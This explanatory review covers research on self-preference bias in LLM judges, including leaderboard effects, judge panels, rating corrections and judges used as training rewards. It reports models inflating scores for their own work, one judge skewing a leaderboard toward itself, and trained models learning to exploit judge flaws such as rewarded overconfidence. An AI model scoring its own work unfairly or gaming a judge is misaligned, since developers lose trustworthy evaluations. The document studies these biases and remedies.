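The choice of reference score can also change the result when a model rates its own work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe what makes a business a low or high risk for a payment network. Each model wrote one set of five descriptions, from very low to very high risk, and named three types of business for each level, such as grocery stores or betting. The models then scored all five sets from 0 to 10, repeating each evaluation ten times. Twenty-six payments industry experts also scored the sets, without knowing which model had written them.

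The table compares each model's score for its own work with the average from the other four models and the average from the experts. The models knew who had written each set.

| Model | Score for its own work | Difference from other models | Difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.79 |
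| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.01 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude both seem to underrate themselves when the other models' scores are the reference. When the experts' scores are used instead, GPT-5.1's ratings of itself match almost exactly, and Claude seems to overrate itself. The results differ because the models were more lenient than the experts, by 0.46 points on average. The other three models overrated themselves by both standards.

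GPT-5.1's near-perfect match is partly luck. The average of the experts' scores for its work has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so a gap of 0.01 is indistinguishable from one of 0.1. The experts' opinions are also only one possible reference. Wang and colleagues compared the models' risk levels with four years of payment data as well. Claude came first by both standards, but GPT-5.1, whose work the experts had ranked second, had only the fourth-highest correlation with the payment data (0.56).

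None of the differences in the table measures self-preference, because they leave out how each model scored its rivals. Claude scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points below the other judges' average and its own work 0.31 points below. Compared with the other models, it was about equally strict with both.

The result changes when the experts' scores are the reference. The published figures imply that Claude gave GPT-5.1's work about 8.80, 0.28 points less than its own. The experts scored Claude's work only 0.07 points higher than GPT-5.1's, so Claude favoured its own work by about 0.21 points. GPT-5.1 instead favoured Claude's work, giving it 9.02 and its own 8.80, a larger gap than the experts saw. Each model produced only one set of descriptions, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about either model.

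A positive prediction error is therefore a reason to look for self-preference, but it isn't evidence of self-preference until the same model has rated comparable answers by others. A negative error doesn't rule out self-preference, since in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers low but ranked them high.

### Does accurate prediction rule out self-preference?

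The opposite argument is that a model can't be biased if it correctly predicts a fair judge's scores. This argument is strongest when the prediction is the model's own opinion of its answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If Qwen's scores always matched a fair judge's, Qwen wouldn't be overrating its answers.

But Qwen could still underrate other models' answers. Suppose two answers both deserve a 6, and a model gives its own a 6 and the other a 4. Its prediction for its own answer is exactly right, but it favours itself by 2 points. An experiment in which a model scores only its own answers would not detect this bias.

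The argument is weaker still when the model has learned to predict scores from the judge's own marks. After Qwen was trained on GPT-5.4's marks, the marks it wrote after its own answers were closer to GPT-5.4's. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen also became fairer when comparing its answer with another model's. Like the model in case 1, Qwen could have learned which marks GPT-5.4 tends to give without changing which answers it would choose itself.

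Typical prediction errors are also too large to rule out a small bias. After training, Qwen's marks on HelpSteer2 were still off by an average of at least 1.3 points out of 9. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured a self-preference of around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.2 points on Qwen's scale. A bias of that size would barely affect the average error.

To predict a judge's scores for individual answers, a model needs some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can have this ability and still favour their own work. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Each answer's reference score was the average of the scores GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it.

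The researchers first checked whether each model could choose the better of two answers whose reference scores were at least 2.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. They then had the model compare its own answer with others that scored within 0.25 points of it. The model saw each pair in both orders, and they counted a preference for its own answer only if it picked that answer both times.

Some judges give more consistent verdicts than others, so the researchers also tested each model on equally good pairs written by other models. They chose one answer in each pair in advance and counted how often the model picked it both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. The table shows nine of the thirteen models that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time in the first test.

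| Judge | Chose the clearly better answer | Picked its own answer | Picked the chosen answer by another model | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 85% | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 85% | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
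| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Yang and colleagues call the first six "Machiavellian Judges" because they can recognise quality but still favour their own answers. A judge that simply found its own style clearer would produce the same results, so they don't establish the deliberate strategy that the name suggests. Claude and Llama were about as good as the six at recognising the better answer, but they disfavoured their own. Skill at judging didn't remove the bias or determine its direction.

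The two tests used different kinds of comparison, which helps explain how skill and bias can coexist. A judge can be fair when one answer is obviously better and favour its own answer only when the choice is close. If researchers tested its predictions on a mixture of good and bad answers, most of its correct predictions would come from the obvious cases, and a bias in close cases would hardly show.

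The size of the bias is less certain. The researchers say that subtracting the second rate removes general preferences for style or length, but it can't remove them fully. A judge that likes long answers and usually writes them will often pick its own answer for its length. In pairs by other models, the answer chosen in advance is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one, so the judge's preference for length averages out of the second rate. Subtracting that rate therefore leaves the effect of length in the final figure. Some of LongCat's 31 points could come from a general preference that its own answers happen to match.

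The reference score comes from two LLM judges, which may share biases too. Three human experts checked it by grouping answers of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the score in 79.8% of cases on whether two answers were equally good. This is fairly good agreement because the experts worked mostly on close cases, but about a fifth of those pairs may not have been evenly matched.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models with a strong preference for their own answers. Each model chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of making one overall judgment. The answer chosen on at least three of the five won. The idea is that a familiar style may sway a general impression but shouldn't make an answer look more accurate.

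This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the models still recognised clearly better answers about as well. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The study didn't test whether the remedy also changes how well a model predicts another judge.

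### Does agreement between judges show a shared sense of quality?

Training improved Qwen's predictions of how judges from Anthropic and Google would score its answers, and Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that Qwen had learned a general notion of quality. The best argument for this is that three companies trained the judges separately, so learning a peculiarity of GPT-5.4 shouldn't help Qwen predict Claude's or Gemini's scores. LLM judges also agree with people to some extent, so at least part of what the judges have in common is probably a sense of quality.

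But judges can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose the quality of the answer, a shared liking for tidy formatting that is unrelated to quality, and chance each contribute equally to the variance in judges' scores. The correlation between two judges' scores would then be 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the judges didn't care about formatting but quality contributed twice as much variance.

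Comparing the judges' scores with people's would distinguish the two situations. If people's scores reflected only quality and the same amount of chance variation, their correlation with a judge's scores would be 0.41 in the first situation and 0.67 in the second. Adding more judges that favor tidy formatting in the same way wouldn't help.

There is evidence that judges share errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, models from five companies gave higher scores than the experts in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and author. In the multilingual comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, a majority vote among the five best judges matched the human verdict 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vote should have cancelled out some of the judges' mistakes if they were unrelated. Shared errors may explain why the vote did no better than the best judge,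 although the weaker judges could also have outvoted that judge when it was right.

LLM judges may even share a bias with models' descriptions of themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models fill in a questionnaire about their own habits. Then 151 people and three LLM judges rated samples of the models' actual behaviour. One of the five traits measured was responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

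No judge rated models from its own developer, so a preference for its own company's models can't explain the difference. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the difference. If researchers had checked the self-descriptions only against LLM judges, they might have concluded that models know how responsive they are.

The result is still weak evidence. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it concerned only one of five traits, with no correction for testing several. Contreras calls it suggestive and notes that 25 models are too few to rule out a common cause behind all three sets of ratings. The questionnaire also asked about general habits, whereas Qwen marked particular answers.

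Qwen's results with new judges therefore don't prove that it learned to recognise quality. They are even weaker evidence about self-preference, because Qwen wrote all the answers and none of the three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini) scored its own. Even if the judges agreed perfectly about Qwen's answers, each could still favour its own answers.

### The experiment that would settle the question

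To find out whether self-prediction and self-preference are related, researchers would need to measure both in the same models, using the same answers. A limited search found no published experiment that does this. Several studies have some of the parts:

| Study | Compares own and rival answers | Varies what the judge knows about authorship | Has human ratings | Tests how well a model predicts a judge's scores |
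|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by showing or hiding names | Yes | No |
| Chae and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with true and false labels | No | No |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Yes, for two judges | No | Yes | No |
| Ansari and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by showing or hiding names | Not yet complete | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Own answers only | No | No | Yes, after answering |
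| Ashley and colleagues | Own answers only | No | No | Yes, before answering |

Wang and colleagues' study comes closest because it lacks only the predictions. But it would need many more answers, since each model wrote only one set of descriptions.

In the full experiment, several models would answer the same few hundred requests, and people would rate all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would pair each model's answers with other models' answers that people had rated about equally. The model would score both answers in each pair and, in a separate conversation, predict the scores a named external judge would give them. It would see the judge's rubric both times, so that different scoring instructions couldn't explain a difference between its score and its prediction. The external judge would score every answer several times to show how consistent its scores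 are.

Each model would see the answers unlabeled, labeled as its own, and labeled as another model's. As in Chae and colleagues' experiment, half of the labels would be false, and none would name a model, since a name also brings in the model's reputation. In Wang and colleagues' study, hiding the names reduced the gap between the models' scores for their own work and the other judges' scores by an average of 26%, but in Ansari and colleagues' study, it made self-preference slightly stronger.

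The researchers would calculate two differences for each pair:

self-preference = (R own − R rival) − (Q own − Q rival)

favouritism in prediction = (P own − P rival) − (E own − E rival)

The second shows whether a model overestimates how much the judge will favour its answer over the rival's. Subtracting the rival's scores removes general optimism, such as the 8s for both letters in case 2. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific requests, used a similar formula, with other LLM judges as the reference. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. Sol also scored all eight other models lower than the other judges did, which its score for its own work alone wouldn't have shown.

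The labels would provide the clearest test. The external judge never sees them, so telling a model "you wrote this" gives it little reason to change its prediction of the judge's score. If the label raised both the model's own score and its prediction, the same bias would probably be affecting both, and errors in self-prediction could serve as a warning of self-preference. If it raised only the model's own score, the model would be separating its own scoring from its prediction, and even perfect predictions would not be evidence that it scores its own answers fairly. If it raised only the prediction, the model would be predicting that the judge favours its answers without favouring them itself.

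Comparing models with one another would be less reliable than measuring the effect of a label within each model, which can be done over hundreds of answers. With eight models, the correlation between the two differences would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The researchers would also need several people to rate each answer, to reduce random errors in the human scores.

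## Consequences for automated evaluation

Developers already use LLM judges to rank and train models, even though nobody seems to have run that experiment. The existing evidence can still show where a judge's bias might change a decision and how much the usual remedies help.

### Leaderboards

Even a small bias can decide which model ranks first when the top scores are close. *K-Bench* shows how, because it reports each judge's scores separately. In August 2026, K-Dense, a company that sells a scientific agent, had nine models work on 178 requests from its users. A typical request might include gene-activity data and ask which genes differ between samples. Three judges opened the resulting files and scored each run from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were both judges and contestants, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was only a judge.

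K-Bench measures how much a judge favours itself by comparing two gaps:

excess self-scoring = (judge's average for itself − judge's average for the others) − (other judges' average for it − other judges' average for the others)

For Sol, this is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09), or +0.83 points. For Grok, it is (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76), or +0.11.

The table shows the top five models. The last two columns are new calculations from the judges' averages.

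| Model | Sol's score | Qwen's score | Grok's score | Average | Without the model's own score | Without Sol as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 | 8.04 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | 7.61 | 7.61 | 8.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 | 7.46 | 7.46 | 7.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.68 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | 7.26 | 6.96 | 6.80 | 7.36 |

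Only Sol ranks itself first. It does so because it gave Claude Opus 5 a 6.40, while the other two judges gave 8.15 and 8.29. Sol gave its own work a 7.90, which is lower than the score either of the other judges gave it.

The simplest remedy, leaving out a model's own verdict, makes things slightly worse, because Sol's average rises and its lead over Opus grows from about 0.4 points to 0.5. Removing Sol from the panel altogether puts Opus ahead by about 0.1. With only 178 requests, a gap that small could easily be chance, and K-Bench treats first place as unresolved.

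Removing Sol also moves Kimi K3 above GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Sol scored Opus, Kimi and Grok an average of 1.5 points lower than the other judges did, but Luna only 0.4 points lower and itself only 0.2. Barring models from judging their own answers would not remove Sol's leniency toward Luna. These figures also suggest that +0.83 is an underestimate, because the formula's average for "the others" includes very weak models, whose scores had little room to fall.

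No person scored any of the runs, so Sol may have been right about Opus. The judges flagged overclaiming, such as presenting unfinished work as complete, in 33% of assessments of Opus and 6% of assessments of Sol. If Sol penalises overclaiming more than the other judges, its scores could reflect a stricter standard that OpenAI's models happen to meet. But the flags come from the same three judges, so they can't show whether Sol was right.

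The evidence supports ranking models that are far apart. The three judges put the nine models in nearly the same order (agreement of 0.955 out of 1). They disagreed much more about whether the work was good enough. Sol judged 22% of runs fully successful, while Qwen judged 49% so. On K-Bench's scale, an 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Two models averaged at least 8 from Qwen and Grok, but none did from Sol.

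Self-scoring can distort the bottom of a ranking too. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven models answer questions about pictures. Each model then marked everyone's answers against a reference answer, which gave an 11-by-11 table of judges and authors. To separate favouritism from good answers and generous marking, the researchers calculated

self-preference = share of its own answers the judge passes − author's average − judge's average + overall average

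Suppose a judge passes 60% of its own answers, while all judges together pass 50% of those answers. Suppose also that the judge passes 55% of everything it marks, while the overall average is 50%. Its self-preference is 5 points, which is the 10-point gap on its own answers minus the 5-point gap on everything it marks.

All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points, and the other ten averaged about 1.6.

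The weakest model's apparent self-preference of 12.9 points may come mostly from poor judging. The weakest author's answers passed 33% of the time and the strongest author's 63%. If the weakest model passed every author's answers at the same rate, and the overall average was near 48%, the midpoint of those two rates, it would seem to favour itself by about 15 points. Poor judging can't explain the positive results for strong models in the same way.

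Whatever the cause, a benchmark in which models grade their own answers would inflate the weakest model's score the most. The choice of judge also affects scores about as much as the choice of model, since the overall share of answers each judge passed ranged from 40% to 72%.

### Panels of judges

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If three judges each get 10% of verdicts wrong, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

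In the study by Teja and colleagues, the majority vote of eleven judges matched the human verdict on 96.0% of 400 conversations (16 errors), compared with 92.5% (30 errors) for the best single judge. But the judges had a reference answer, and eight of the eleven were Qwen models, so the result is weak evidence about the benefit of using judges from different developers. On the open-ended comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, a vote among five judges did no better than the best single judge.

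A majority vote on a small panel can also hide disagreement. In 335 K-Bench runs, two judges called the work fully successful and the third did not. The third judge was Sol in 311 of those runs. Its dissent has no effect on a majority vote, but it does lower an average score. Opus leads Sol by 75% to 71% in the share of runs that a majority called successful, but Sol leads on average score.

Neither method can remove an error that most of the judges share. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba decide whether passages were relevant to search queries. On one set of queries, in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, the models called a passage relevant when people had not. They made the opposite mistake in only 4% to 11% of cases. Since all four erred mostly in the same direction, averaging their verdicts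 would leave most of the bias in place. Giving confident verdicts more weight wouldn't help much either, because the models averaged over 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong.

The study doesn't report how often the models overrated the same passage, which determines how much a vote among them could help. A limited search found no recent study that directly measured how closely errors correlate between judges from different developers. The best available clue comes from Mikhailov and colleagues, whose five best judges all contradicted the human label in the same way in 8.9% of cases.

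Asking for each comparison in both orders helps with some errors more than others. When Yu and colleagues did this, the models chose the less relevant passage both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs. But the two choices conflicted in 24% to 45% of pairs, leaving those pairs undecided.

### Correcting the ratings

Researchers can also try to reduce each judge's bias. Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by about a third on average by having judges compare answers on separate criteria. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team from the one that trained Qwen to predict GPT-5.4's marks. It instead corrects the ratings calculated from a judge's verdicts.

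Their method adapts Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, which sets the size of the change, is normally fixed at 32. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to set K and replace the result with a fraction, based on how closely each answer resembles the one the judge wrote for the same prompt. For a win by a very similar answer, it might set the result to 0.7 and K to 20, so the winner gains only 4 points.

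The network learns, without human ratings, to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges, which are also the models being rated. On 100 new prompts, the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same model fell by 63.4%. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and people's rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

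A plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten judges has little reason to use UDA. UDA could be more useful to someone who can run only one, though that judge would still have to write its own answer to every prompt. All these correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten models.

Agreement between judges also doesn't reliably show whether the correction worked. Removing the information about the judge's own answer reduced the spread even more, by 66.2%, but it lowered the correlation with people to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

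The researchers' argument for following the consensus shows its limit. In their simplified model,

corrected bias = α × judge's own bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Suppose α is 0.5 and three judges have biases of +60, 0 and −60 points toward a model. The correction shrinks these to +30, 0 and −30. If the biases are +70, +60 and +50, they become +65, +60 and +55. The correction brings the judges closer together but never changes their average bias. The researchers acknowledge that UDA could even reinforce a bias that most judges share.

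### Self-prediction in place of a judge

Replacing the judge with a model's own prediction of its score would save money but remove the outside assessment. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction.

Suppose a small model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions well and 300 badly. It predicts a bad answer for 240 of the 300, but also for 140 of the 700. It passes those 380 questions to a larger model and answers the other 620 itself, 60 of them badly. The share of its answers that are bad falls from 30% to just under 10%, and the larger model handles 38% of the questions instead of all of them. A developer would need these figures to decide whether the system was worth using. In what they call a feasibility study, Ashley and colleagues tested how accurately models predict their grades, but not how much such a system would save or how many bad answers it would let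 through.

Choosing among drafts is less risky, because a wrong choice still gives the user a draft the model might have written anyway. Zhang and colleagues could use their training data for a first check, comparing the judge's mark for the draft Qwen rated highest with the judge's average mark for all eight drafts of the same prompt. They don't report this comparison, and a proper test would need new prompts.

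Even if the predictions were right on average, the chosen draft's predicted score would usually be too high, because picking the highest of eight predictions tends to favor overestimates. A developer could use the predictions to choose a draft but shouldn't rely on that draft's predicted score to decide whether the answer is good enough to show.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured self-prediction in a working product. The nearest evidence concerns models that grade students' answers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated how many grades could go out without a teacher's check if no more than 10% of those grades could be wrong. They used each model's stated confidence to decide which grades to trust:

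| Type of answer | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Short science answers | 9% | 31% |
| Short answers on electronics | 3% | 17% |
| Long chemistry answers | 0.5% | 4% |

Teachers would still have to check at least two thirds of the grades. One reason is that the models were nearly always confident, with 86% of confidence values above 0.8 across this measure and a similar one. The researchers tested existing student answers, not a grading system in use, and a model may be better or worse at predicting marks for its own work. But the results show that predictions can be better than chance and still save little work when errors must be strictly limited.

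### Judges as training rewards

A biased judge can do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because training changes the model to suit the judge. If a judge gives extra points to any answer that sounds certain, a model rewarded by that judge will learn to sound certain, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the model also earns a reward for predicting the judge's marks. Its predictions become more accurate as it learns that the judge gives two extra points to answers that sound certain. The developer can't detect this flaw from the accuracy of the predictions, because the model has to learn the flaw to predict the marks accurately.

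Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4's scores for both rewards. Qwen's answers also improved by Claude's and Gemini's scores, though those judges may share some of GPT-5.4's preferences.

The risk would grow if developers saved money by using the model's predictions as the reward. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated faulty code higher when it appeared in their own turn. If a model overrated its mistakes in the same way, training would make those mistakes more common.

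A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tracked both a judge's scores and human ratings through the same training run and showed only the judge's scores rising, so how often this happens is unknown. But judges do respond to features other than quality. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages while trying to keep their meaning, all four models tended to rate them as less relevant. Training with such a judge could encourage a model to write more without adding anything useful. However, part of the drop in ratings may have been deserved, since a summary can lose details and another language model checked whether the meaning had survived.

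### Checking a sample with people

Human ratings can reveal an error that all the judges share. After a training run, people could compare the model's old and new answers without knowing which was which. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a 65% preference. By the same method, detecting a 55% preference would take more than 1,000. A small sample can therefore show a large decline in the quality of the answers, but not a slight one.

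If people review only the answers on which judges disagree, they will miss the errors the judges share. They will miss few when there is a reference answer. In the sample from Teja and colleagues, unanimous verdicts matched people's 99.1% of the time, compared with 94.8% for split verdicts. For open-ended requests, where unanimous judges can still contradict people, the sample that people review should also include answers on which every judge agrees.

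People's ratings are also less reliable on open-ended work. The two annotators in Teja and colleagues' study agreed on 97.5% of conversations, but they only had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. The raters in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study scored broader qualities and agreed much less, so each open-ended answer would need several raters.

For K-Bench, a useful sample would include runs by both Opus and Sol on the same requests, scored by scientists who don't know which model produced each run. If the scientists rated Opus's runs about as highly as Sol's, then Sol scored Opus too low. If they rated Opus's runs well over a point lower than Sol's, then the other two judges scored Opus too high.
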